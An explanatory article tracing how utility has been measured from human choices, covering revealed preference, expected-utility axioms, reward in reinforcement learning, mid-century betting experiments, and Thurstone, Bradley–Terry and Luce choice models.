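# Estimating utility from human choices, from Luce's choice models to reinforcement learning

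## What utility, choice and reward mean

Two research traditions have tried to put numbers on what is worth having. Economists and psychologists watched people choose between gambles, groceries or ways of getting to work, and estimated from their choices how much each option was worth to them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine learns by trial and error, started instead with a number, the reward, and had the machine learn behaviour that would maximise it. For decades the reward came from a programmer's code or from the score of a game.

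Chatbot developers have since combined these traditions. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how they fit a model to people's choices between pairs of texts, then use the model's output as the reward. The paper also stresses that "preference" and "reward" come from different fields, with different assumptions about what the numbers mean, so the two words need separate definitions.

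### Orderings and interval scales

Utility is a number that an observer attaches to an option so that higher numbers stand for more preferred options. The word used to mean an amount of felt pleasure, a usage that Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, traces to economists of the 1870s, including William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that social scientists should limit themselves to how a person ranks options, because nobody could measure the pleasure accurately. John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen argued this more forcefully in the 1930s. Preference became the basic notion, so in the later usage tea gets a higher number because a person prefers it, and its utility does not explain the preference.

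What utility numbers mean depends on the kind of scale. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 2 for Bangkok and 3 for Cardiff represent that ranking, but so do 1, 2 and 300, because only the order of the numbers matters on an ordinal scale. For a finite set of options, such numbers exist whenever a person can compare any two options and their rankings are transitive. Transitivity means, for example, that if they like Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, they like Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.

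Ordinal utilities only rank outcomes, so their averages are meaningless. If one coin toss is between prizes with utilities 2 and 4, and another is between prizes with utilities 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5, and the first toss looks better. Replacing the 5 with 10 leaves the person's ranking of the prizes unchanged, but it raises the second average to 5 and makes the second toss look better.

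On an interval scale, the relative sizes of the differences are also meaningful, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. For example, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but if today's temperature rise was twice yesterday's in Celsius, it was also twice yesterday's in Fahrenheit. If the traveller's interval-scale utilities are 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives 1, 4 and 5. The steps are now 3 and 1, so their ratio is unchanged.

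The same holds for any new scale u′ = a·u + b with a positive. Subtracting one utility from another cancels b, and dividing one difference by another cancels a. The new scale also keeps gambles in the same order by average utility, because each new average is a times the old average plus b.

Each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so the numbers can't be compared across people. Two travellers may both have scores of 0, 0.75 and 1, even though one loves Cardiff and the other dislikes every destination but dislikes Cardiff least.

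### What a purchase reveals

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice, without reference to states of mind. He wanted to "start anew … dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. Da Silva and Bonini (2026), in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, still define revealed preference by the inference from observed choices to preferences. Researchers now also use the phrase more loosely, for any preference inferred from real decisions rather than from answers to hypothetical questions.

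Samuelson required that a person who reveals a preference for x over y should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Economists call this consistency condition the weak axiom of revealed preference.

A shopper spends $6 on four apples at $1 each and one pear at $2. She could have afforded one apple and two pears, which would have cost $5. The next week apples cost $2 and pears $1, and she buys one apple and two pears for $4. Her preferences need not have changed, because her old basket would now cost $9. If it had cost $4 or less, she would have broken the axiom.

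Choices of this sort yield only an ordering. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a test that checks whether each purchased basket can be given a number V that meets two conditions. If the shopper bought one basket when another was cheaper at the same prices, the basket she bought must have the larger V. If the two cost the same, its V must be at least as large. If such numbers exist for the whole record of purchases, the record is consistent with a shopper who maximises some utility function.

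In the fruit example, V only has to be higher for the first basket than for the second. The values 2 and 1 satisfy this, and so do 1,000 and 1. Further purchases add more inequalities of the same form, and any change to the values that keeps their order still satisfies all of them. The record of purchases therefore doesn't show whether she prefers x to y by more than she prefers y to z.

### What a gamble adds

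An observer can learn the size of the gaps between a person's utilities only from choices that depend on it. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices between gambles do, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern turned the idea into a theorem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

Suppose the traveller can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the ticket when p is close to 1, takes Bangkok when p is close to 0, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is where the figure 0.75 came from. If it is 1/10, Bangkok is barely better than Amsterdam.

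This reading takes for granted that she values a ticket at its expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what has to be true of her preferences for that to hold. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the requirements as four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
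- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B for her, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same chance of some third thing does not alter her preference between them. If she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
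- Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. The question about Bangkok is a search for that mixture.

A person's preferences over gambles meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of prize xᵢ. Any other function with this property has the form a·u + b, where a > 0. So once an observer chooses the zero and unit of the utility scale, the person's preferences determine the utility of every prize.

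The method also separates utility from money. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* gives the example of someone who is indifferent between $600 for sure and a gamble that pays $500 with probability 0.4 and $1,000 with probability 0.6. If we set u($500) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, then u($600) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The first $100 above $500 therefore adds 0.6 to this person's utility, while the next $400 adds only 0.4.

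### Reward in reinforcement learning

The word "reward" came to reinforcement learning from the study of animal behaviour. Lambert and colleagues connect it with the psychologists Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner, in whose work a reward indicates how good an action was. Evolution has determined much of what animals find rewarding, but someone has to choose what counts as a reward for a machine.

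Suppose a cleaning robot must find its way back to its charging dock. The program that controls the robot is the agent. At each step, the agent gets an observation, such as a sensor reading, and picks an action, such as moving one square forward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A programmer also writes a reward function, which returns a number after every step. In this example, it returns +10 for the move that reaches the dock, which ends the run, and −1 for any other move. This is a programmed reward, because the programmer set the numbers directly instead of inferring them from anyone's choices.

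The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the sum of its rewards over a run. Most systems give later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise is then r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward at the first step. With γ = 0.9, a direct route of three moves earns −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. A route with two extra moves earns about 3.12, so going straight to the dock is better. If chance affects the outcome, for instance because the wheels sometimes slip, the agent maximises the expected value of the sum, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambler maximises expected utility.

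Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward, can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues analyse this "reward hypothesis" and connect the summing of rewards to utility theory.

An agent receives reward at every step, while utility usually belongs to a whole outcome, such as a holiday or a basket of fruit. Bowling and colleagues connect the two by treating the agent's history, meaning its full sequence of observations and actions, as the outcome. If someone's preferences over gambles between histories satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility.

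Splitting that utility into step-by-step rewards takes a fifth axiom. Put the same step in front of two different histories, and the strength of the preference between them must shrink by the discount factor for that step, or stay as it was if the factor is 1. The utility of a history then obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where t is the first step, h is everything after it, and an empty history has utility 0. For the robot's direct route the calculation starts from the end. The last move is worth 10. The last two are worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and all three are worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, the same total as before.

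A programmer has less freedom in setting step rewards than an economist has in setting a utility scale, whose zero is a matter of convention. Doubling every reward doubles every total and changes no ranking. Adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking, because longer routes collect the constant more often. If 3 is added to each reward in the example, the direct route earns 14.33 and the detour earns about 15.41. A robot that wandered forever without docking would earn 20, so it would do better never to dock. In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, therefore, the preferences fix the reward function only up to a positive multiplier.

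### A timeline of the two traditions

The dates for reinforcement learning up to 2013 follow Lambert and colleagues' history.

| Year | Measuring what people value | Building machines that learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Ramsey proposes gambles as a measure of strength of preference | |
| 1927 | The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone publishes a method for scaling sensations from repeated comparisons | |
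| 1938 | Samuelson defines preference by choice | |
| 1944 | Von Neumann and Morgenstern publish their theorem | |
| 1951 | Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee publish utilities of money that they measured from real bets | |
| 1957 | | Richard Bellman publishes the equation that later programs use to estimate future reward |
| 1959 | R. Duncan Luce publishes his axiom about how often people choose each option | |
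| 1960s | | Engineers take up the term "reinforcement learning" |
| 1974 | Daniel McFadden publishes the conditional logit model of everyday choices | |
| 1988 | | Sutton publishes temporal-difference learning, which updates predictions of reward during a run |
| 1992 | | Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan publish Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation |
| 2013 | | A neural network learns to play video games with the score as its reward |
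| 2017 | People's comparisons of short clips of behaviour supply the data | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind train agents on a reward that they fit to those comparisons |

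## Measuring utility from bets, 1948 to 1964

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows how to derive utilities from choices between gambles, but an experimenter still has to get people to choose. Asking people to imagine the options saves money, though economists distrusted this approach and had already criticised Thurstone for using it. In 1930 he asked a woman to make hypothetical choices between a bundle, such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes, and more than 200 other bundles. From her answers he drew curves through the bundles that she seemed to value equally. The economist Mordecai Ezekiel objected in 1932 that people's answers to questions can differ from what they do (Moscati, 2004, *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*).

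The statistician Allen Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman turned this objection into a requirement in 1942. They wrote that a satisfactory experiment needs "actual reactions to actual stimuli", which rules out questionnaires about imaginary goods. Someone who misjudges how much she would like an imaginary hat loses nothing by it. The requirement also limits experimenters to prizes they can afford to give away, so the experiments that followed measured the utility of small sums of money.

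### From indifference to a number

Frederick Mosteller, a statistician at Harvard, had worked with Wallis and Friedman during the war. In early 1948 he began planning an experiment to measure the utility of money. Friedman and the statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage advised him, and his doctoral student Philip Nogee joined him. Moscati found no mention of the 1942 criticism in the letters he read, but Mosteller and Nogee did use real money.

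They offered people bets of a single form. A person could refuse the bet, in which case nothing happened, or accept it and either win a prize x with probability p or lose 5 cents. To fix the zero and unit of the scale, Mosteller and Nogee gave "nothing happens" a utility of 0 and the loss of 5 cents a utility of −1. If a person is indifferent between accepting and refusing, the two options have the same expected utility:

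p·u(x) + (1 − p)·(−1) = 0, and therefore u(x) = (1 − p)/p.

At p = 1/3 the prize has a utility of 2, and at p = 1/11 it has a utility of 10. The formula does not include the amount of money, so the experimenter sets the utility by choosing p, then searches for the prize that makes the person indifferent.

Suppose someone is indifferent when the prize is 12 cents at p = 1/3 and 80 cents at p = 1/11. For her, 12 cents has a utility of 2 and 80 cents a utility of 10. If she cared only about her average winnings, prizes of 10 cents and 50 cents would have been enough, because they make the bets fair. Her utility rises more slowly than the money, so her curve is concave and she turns down fair bets. Someone with a convex curve, whose utility rises faster than the money, accepts some bets that are worse than fair.

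Mosteller and Nogee varied the prize because they thought most people are more familiar with amounts of money than with probabilities. In the theory, they could equally well have fixed the prize and varied the probability, as in the example of the traveller and the ticket to Cardiff.

Utilities measured this way also predict choices the person has not yet made, and Friedman and Savage proposed in 1948 to test the theory with such predictions. Moscati illustrates the test with the person for whom u($500) = 0, u($600) = 0.6 and u($1,000) = 1. Suppose she is also indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a gamble that pays $10,000 with probability 0.2 and $500 otherwise. Then 0.2 × u($10,000) = 1, so u($10,000) = 5. She should now be indifferent between $600 for sure and a gamble that pays $10,000 with probability 0.12 and $500 otherwise, because 0.12 × 5 = 0.6. If she clearly prefers one, she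 is not maximising expected utility.

### Poker dice at Harvard

For *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), Mosteller and Nogee tested ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard between February and May 1949. Each man got $1 to play with at the start of a session. They showed him a card with a prize and a poker dice hand, such as the pair in 66431. If he accepted the bet, he rolled five dice. He won the prize if he rolled a better hand, such as the three twos in 22263, and otherwise he lost 5 cents. Prizes ran from 2.5 cents to $5.07.

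The experimenters told the men the true odds of beating every hand. The chances of winning ranged from two thirds to just under 1 percent. The formula above converts these chances into seven points on each man's utility curve, at utilities of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101.

A single choice to accept or refuse a bet cannot show that a person is indifferent to it. Mosteller and Nogee therefore repeated each offer and called a subject indifferent when he accepted it half the time, a definition they took from Thurstone's work on fluctuating judgements. If he accepted a bet with a 10-cent prize three times out of ten and the same bet with a 14-cent prize seven times out of ten, his point of indifference would lie between 10 and 14 cents.

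They obtained curves for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to have concave curves and the guardsmen convex ones. Mosteller described the difference to the student newspaper in 1950. According to The Harvard Crimson's *'Roll' em!' Cry Soc. Rel. Guinea Pigs*, the students insisted on fair odds, while the guardsmen would bet against the odds once the prize was large enough to interest them. (The man who stuck most carefully to good odds won the least over the whole experiment, which Mosteller put down to its short run.)

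Mosteller also told the newspaper that a dollar meant more to the guardsmen than to the Harvard men. The curves cannot support that comparison, because each measures utility in its own arbitrary unit. A convex curve means only that a guardsman's utility rises faster over large prizes than over small ones.

In the second part of the experiment the men faced two hands at once. They won one prize for beating only the weaker hand and another for beating both, and lost 5 cents if they beat neither. Mosteller and Nogee used each man's curve to predict which of these bets he would accept. They wrote that the predictions "are not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct", and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that people maximise expected utility. Three Stanford researchers who set out to improve on the experiment complained that the article never specified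 its predictions exactly, which made it hard to judge how much their success or failure would prove.

### A die without a favourite side

The Stanford group consisted of the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel. They worried mainly about the p in Mosteller and Nogee's formula, because the experimenter puts in the true probability, but a person decides by how likely the prize feels. Psychologists who studied betting in the late 1940s had found that people overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones.

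If the felt probability is unknown, the equation for indifference has two unknowns. The person in the earlier example, who wants a prize of 80 cents before she will accept a bet with a winning probability of 1/11, may judge the odds correctly and give 80 cents a utility of 10. Or her utility may be proportional to money, so that 80 cents is worth 16, and she may feel that her chance of winning is only 1/17. Both accounts fit her choice. Mosteller and Nogee had recognised that their data could be read either way.

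Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, describe how they avoided this problem in the spring of 1954. They looked for an event that people considered exactly as likely to happen as not. To test an event, they offered people a choice between two bets with the same pair of prizes. The first bet paid the larger prize if the event happened, and the second paid it if the event did not. A person who thinks the event more likely than not will prefer the first bet.

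A tossed coin failed the test because most people favoured heads or tails. Bets on whether a die would land odd or even also failed, as did bets on whether two coins would match. The experimenters succeeded with a die that had the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. All nineteen subjects treated the two syllables as equally likely, in the sense that adding one cent to either bet was enough to make them choose it. The experimenters rotated three such dice so that no syllable could win twice in a row, and after the opening rounds they left all the throws until the end, because runs of luck had changed people's choices in the pilot study.

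Once both outcomes have a felt probability of one half, the probabilities cancel. If a person is indifferent between a bet that pays x or y and a bet that pays z or w, then

u(x) + u(y) = u(z) + u(w).

Davidson and colleagues set the utility of losing 4 cents at −1 and of winning 6 cents at +1, then found four more amounts in turn. The last column below gives the results for Subject 1.

| Amount sought | Choice that determines it | Utility | Subject 1 |
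|---|---|---|---|
| c | 6¢ or c, against a certain loss of 4¢ | −3 | −11¢ to −10¢ |
| d | d or c, against 6¢ or −4¢ | 3 | 11¢ to 12¢ |
| f | d or f, against 6¢ or c | −5 | −18¢ to −15¢ |
| g | g or f, against 6¢ or −4¢ | 5 | 14¢ to 18¢ |

In the top row, for example, indifference means that 1 + u(c) = −1 − 1, so u(c) = −3. The results are ranges because the subjects gave the same answer whenever they faced the same pair of bets, so the experimenters could not use Mosteller and Nogee's half-the-time rule. Instead, they looked for the one-cent change that made a subject switch his choice. Subject 1 took the gamble when c was a loss of 10 cents and the certain loss of 4 cents when c was a loss of 11, so his indifference point for c lay between 10 and 11. The experimenters then used both ends of that range in the next question, and the uncertainty grew from one cent for c to four cents for g.

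If Subject 1's utility had been proportional to money, the four amounts would have been −14, 16, −24 and 26 cents. His were all closer to zero, so his curve is convex for winnings and concave for losses. Moscati counts ten men with curves of this shape, two with the opposite shape and three with nearly straight lines.

Almost any set of answers produces some numbers, so the table alone would not show that anything had been measured. Davidson and colleagues had made this criticism of Mosteller and Nogee. If the numbers form an interval scale, they must also fit choices that were not used to produce them. For instance, a subject should be indifferent between a bet on 6 cents or f and a bet on −4 cents or c, because the numbers for each bet have the same sum (1 − 5 = −1 − 3). Fifteen of the nineteen subjects passed a series of such checks. Of the four who failed, two had been reluctant to gamble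 with their pay, and two were tense and asked the experimenter for advice.

The figure of fifteen slightly overstates the success. The choice that determined c was the only one with a certain outcome, so a taste or distaste for gambling could distort it. For about a third of the subjects, the first check failed and the experimenters moved c by a cent, recalculated the later amounts and repeated the check. The repeat sessions are better evidence. Eight men came back between a few days and several weeks later, and in 42 of 48 comparisons their new ranges overlapped with the old ones. Four of the six exceptions came from one man, a foreign student who had trouble with the language.

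After measuring utilities, the group could use them to measure felt probabilities. They used a die that could land on only four sides, each with a true probability of 1/4. Seven men took part, five gave consistent answers, and for four of those five the felt probability was below 1/4. The average was about 0.2. An error of that size matters for Mosteller and Nogee's method, since (1 − p)/p is 3 when p is 0.25 and 4 when p is 0.2.

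### Asking for a selling price

Davidson and colleagues needed a series of choices to determine each end of each range. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964) introduced a way to get the same kind of information from a single answer.

1. The experimenter gives a person a wager, such as a coin toss that pays 100 cents on heads and nothing on tails.
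2. The person states the lowest price at which she would sell it.
3. The experimenter draws a buying price at random.
4. If the buying price is at least as high as her stated price, she sells the wager and receives the buying price. If it is lower, she keeps the wager and plays it.

In ordinary bargaining she would ask for more than the wager is worth to her, because asking for more may get her a higher payment. Here a random draw sets the payment, and her answer affects only whether she sells.

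Suppose the wager is worth 40 cents to her, so she would be equally happy with 40 cents in cash. If she asks for 60 and the draw is 50, she keeps a wager worth 40 when she could have had 50. If she asks for 20 and the draw is 30, she has to sell a wager worth 40 for 30. Asking for 40 avoids both mistakes, because she sells at any draw above 40 and keeps the wager at any draw below it.

The general argument assumes that she maximizes expected utility. Let W be the expected utility of the wager and v the amount of cash for which u(v) = W. When the draw is r, she ends up with u(r) if she sells and W if she doesn't. Her overall expected utility is the average of these results over all possible draws, weighted by their probabilities. She makes each term in that average as large as possible by selling when r is above v and keeping the wager when r is below v. Stating v as her price does this for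 every draw, so no other price can do better, whatever the probabilities of the draws.

Many people find the rules confusing. *Explaining the BDM*, a guide for experimenters, recommends presenting them as a list of simple choices: the wager or 1 cent, the wager or 2 cents, and so on. The experimenter picks one line at random and carries out that choice. Stating a selling price is a quick way to fill in the whole list. On this view, even some people who do not maximise expected utility do best by stating their true price, as long as they never choose a gamble when a plainly better one is available.

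Turning the price into a utility still requires the full theory. If u(0¢) = 0 and u(100¢) = 1, a price of 40 cents for the even wager means u(40¢) = 0.5. The experimenter can then offer an even chance of 40 cents or nothing, and the price of that wager has a utility of 0.25. Repeating this gives more points on the utility curve. But a person who sees that her first price becomes a prize in a later wager has a reason to inflate it, so stating her true price is no longer clearly best. Davidson and colleagues had admitted a similar weakness, since their subjects could tell that earlier choices influenced later offers.

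Becker and his co-authors tried the method on two Yale students, with wagers that paid between nothing and 100 cents. As the students got used to the task, their prices came closer to what expected utility theory predicts. According to Moscati, the researchers went back to assuming that people take stated probabilities at face value, and they did not cite the Stanford work. Experimenters now use the selling-price procedure to find out how much people value all sorts of goods, although psychologists later found that people offered two bets often put a higher price on one but choose the other.

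### Small samples and small stakes

The samples were tiny, but Davidson and colleagues treated each man as a separate experiment and concluded only that one can measure utility on an interval scale for some people in suitable conditions. Fifteen successes are decent evidence for that, but they don't show much about how common such people are, especially as the subjects were male students whom an employment office had sent to staple papers.

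The small stakes are a more serious limit. Subject 1's curve covers the range from losing 18 cents to winning 18 cents, and we can't infer from it how the curve continues beyond that range. In 1958 the economists Daniel Ellsberg and Kenneth Arrow both doubted that such results would hold for larger sums. The method was also hard to apply to other goods. In 1955 Davidson and Suppes offered seven music students gambles with classical records as prizes. So many of the choices were intransitive that it was hard even to rank the records. Moscati suggests this was probably because most of the students found the records too similar.

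Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility*, tested how much a measured utility curve improves predictions, using eight sailors from an air base in California. They estimated each man's curve from one set of bets and used it to predict 70 of his later choices, 560 in all. The curves gave 306 correct predictions and 222 wrong ones, and made no prediction in the other 32 cases. Assuming that the men would take the bet with the higher average winnings gave 257 correct predictions and 191 wrong ones, with 112 ties. Where the methods made predictions, their success rates were 58 and 57 percent respectively, so the utility curves got more choices right mainly because they left fewer undecided.

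The curves predicted choices better when the options were far apart in utility. Suppes and Walsh also calculated, for each man, how much larger one utility difference had to be than another before the model could make a firm prediction. Of the 181 firm predictions, 128 were right, or 71 percent. The curves evidently contained some information about what the sailors wanted, but it was too coarse to predict close decisions.

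Economists nevertheless took the early experiments as support for expected utility theory, which was becoming their standard account of risky choice. Friedman and Savage wrote in 1952 that Mosteller and Nogee's results justified "mild optimism". But at a conference in 1961, Suppes called the experimental studies too fragile to support the claims people made for utility theory. He wanted measurements of important decisions and expected researchers in government and industry to make them soon, but they did not. Apparently nobody in economics except Becker and his co-authors tried to measure the utility of money by experiment during the 1960s.

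Moscati argues that economists could put off adding distorted probabilities, confusion over complicated odds and a taste for gambling itself to the theory because the experiments suggested it predicted choices tolerably well without them. All three would have been hard to include. Yet the Stanford experiment was poor evidence that they could safely be ignored, because its designers had gone to great lengths to keep them out. They used a die marked with nonsense syllables, and a theory that holds for bets on such a die may still fail for bets on a coin.

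Economists returned to the subject in the 1970s, when strong experimental evidence against expected utility had accumulated. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky cited both the Harvard and Stanford experiments in their 1979 article on prospect theory, an alternative account of risky choice. They wanted to explain the distortions that Davidson, Suppes and Siegel had worked to eliminate.

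## Turning choice frequencies into a utility scale: Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and Luce

Mosteller and Nogee recorded how often a man accepted each bet and used these frequencies only for finding his point of indifference, but such frequencies also indicate how far apart two options are. Suppose a woman picks tea over coffee nine times out of ten, and coffee over milk six times out of ten. She probably prefers tea to coffee more strongly than she prefers coffee to milk. If she always picked tea over coffee and coffee over milk, her choices would yield only a ranking.

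Donald Davidson, from the Stanford group, took up this idea with the economist Jacob Marschak, who later helped to devise the selling-price method. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, listed the ways in which a theorist could deal with inconsistent choices. One could call them mistakes. One could argue that the options had changed, since a dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes are different things. One could take every reversal as a sign of indifference, but then people would turn out to be indifferent between almost everything. Davidson and Marschak preferred to build the frequencies into the definition of utility:

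P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d),

where P(a, b) is the probability that the person picks a when she has to choose between a and b.

The definition has testable consequences. If the inequality on the right holds, then u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), so P(a, c) must be at least as large as P(b, d). The woman in the example must pick tea over milk at least nine times out of ten, because the gap between tea and milk includes the gap between tea and coffee. If the set contains enough suitable options in between, the frequencies determine u on an interval scale without gambles.

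The method fails when a person always makes the same choice. According to an old adage in the psychology of sensation, differences noticed equally often are equal "unless noticed always or never". Everyone always picks six cents over five cents, and a fortune over nothing. Both frequencies are 1, so the definition would make the two differences in utility equal, which Davidson and Marschak called "intuitively absurd". An experimenter therefore has to compare options that are close enough for the person to sometimes choose each.

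Even then, the definition only ranks the gaps by size. To turn a frequency of 90 percent into a distance, we also need to know how the person's judgement fluctuates. Thurstone had proposed an answer thirty years earlier.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

When psychologists asked people to compare weights, shades of grey or handwriting specimens, the same person gave different answers about the same pair on different occasions. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) explained this by supposing that each item produces an impression whose strength varies between occasions. The impressions cluster around a typical strength, the item's scale value S, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how ambiguous the item is.

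On each occasion the person compares two impressions and picks the stronger. If the impressions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then so does the difference between them. Its mean is S₁ − S₂ and its standard deviation is √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂), where r is the correlation between the two impressions. The person picks the first specimen whenever the difference is positive. The law follows:

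S₁ − S₂ = z · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here z, read from a table of the normal curve, is the number of standard deviations by which the mean difference must exceed zero to produce the observed frequency. A frequency of one half gives a z of 0, two thirds gives 0.43 and 90 percent gives 1.28.

The correlation r can be positive, because a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, or negative, because a fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse by contrast.

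If every pair had its own r, there would always be more unknowns than observations. Thurstone therefore assumed a single r for the whole series. Five specimens then give ten pairs, enough to find the nine unknowns (four scale values, four dispersions and r). He also described simpler versions. In the simplest, which he called Case V, r is zero and all the dispersions are equal. If we use that common dispersion as the unit, the law becomes

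S₁ − S₂ = √2 · z.

A frequency of 76 percent corresponds to a z of about 0.71, which places two specimens about one unit apart. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", but later writers usually mean this version when they compare his theory with others.

Thurstone defended the normal distribution as a definition rather than an assumption about the mind. Because nobody knows what the psychological scale is like, he could space it to make the impressions of one specimen normally distributed. The same spacing must then produce normal distributions for the other specimens, and an experiment can disprove this. He also suggested trying triangular and other shapes.

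Choice frequencies near 50 percent give more precise estimates of distance than those near 0 or 100 percent. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of z is about 0.13 when the true frequency is 55 percent and about 0.37 when it is 99 percent. Thurstone therefore gave less weight to the more lopsided frequencies.

Thurstone's law requires no physical measurement, so he could apply it to opinions and values as well as to weights. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he used people's preferences among nationalities as "a rather severe test" of the law. He also applied it to the seriousness of offences. In *The Measurement of Value*, he recalled working on the problem for many months before he found the law.

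### Scores from a tournament

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked on a similar problem in 1929. He wanted to rate players fairly from the results of a tournament in which they had not all faced the same opponents. He gave each player a positive strength v and supposed that player i beats player j with probability

P(i beats j) = v(i) / (v(i) + v(j)).

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same formula in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, and it is now called the Bradley–Terry model. A player with a strength of 2 beats a player with a strength of 1 in two games out of three. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 200 and 100 would give the same result.

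The estimated strengths are the values that make the observed results most probable. If Ann wins six of nine games against Ben, the best estimate of the ratio of their strengths is 2 to 1. With three players, there may be no strengths that match all the results exactly. Suppose Ann beats Ben, Ben beats Cas, and Ann beats Cas, each in six games out of nine. The first two results suggest strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for Ann, Ben and Cas. With those strengths, Ann would be expected to win more than seven of her nine games against Cas, but she won only six.

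Zermelo's procedure finds the best compromise by repeated correction. It replaces each player's strength by

v(i) ← W(i) / Σ n(i, j)/(v(i) + v(j)),

where W(i) is the number of games that player i won, n(i, j) is the number of games between i and j, and the sum runs over i's opponents. If everyone starts with a strength of 1, Ann's first correction is 12/(9/2 + 9/2) = 1.33. Ben's is then 1.08 and Cas's 0.73. Further rounds bring the ratios close to 2.55 : 1.60 : 1.

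With these strengths, Ann's chance of winning is about 0.615 against Ben and 0.718 against Cas. Her expected number of wins is therefore 9 × 0.615 + 9 × 0.718 = 12, exactly the number she won. At the best-fitting strengths, the model reproduces every player's total wins, even when it misses the results of particular pairings.

Chess organisations use the same formula on a different scale. In the Elo system a lead of 400 rating points means odds of 10 to 1. Statisticians often write the strengths as exponentials, v = eᵘ, which gives

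P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(i) − u(j))).

The probability now depends only on the difference between two numbers, as in Case V of Thurstone's law. An S-shaped logistic curve relates this difference to the probability. It closely resembles the curve for normal noise but has slightly thicker tails.

### Luce's choice axiom

Zermelo, Bradley and Terry picked their formula and fitted it to data. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from a condition on observable choices and extended it from pairs to sets of options of any size.

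Consider a diner who chooses one dish from a long menu. Luce's choice axiom requires that the probability of choosing salmon from the whole menu equal the probability of choosing some fish dish, multiplied by the probability of choosing salmon from a menu of fish dishes alone. In general, if T is part of a larger menu S, and x is in T,

P(x; S) = P(T; S) · P(x; T).

Here P(x; S) is the probability of choosing x from S, and P(T; S) is the probability that the option chosen from S is in T. If the diner has some chance of choosing each option, a formula for all the probabilities follows in a few lines.

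1. Apply the axiom to two options in T. This gives P(x; S) = P(T; S) · P(x; T) and P(y; S) = P(T; S) · P(y; T).
2. Divide the first equation by the second. The common factor cancels, so P(x; S)/P(y; S) = P(x; T)/P(y; T).
3. Now let S contain all the options, and define the strength of each as v(x) = k · P(x; S), where k is any positive number.
4. Rearrange the axiom as P(x; T) = P(x; S)/P(T; S).
5. The probability P(T; S) is the sum of P(y; S) over all y in T. Substitute the strengths, and k cancels.

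The result is the Luce choice rule:

P(x; T) = v(x) / Σ v(y), where the sum runs over all y in T.

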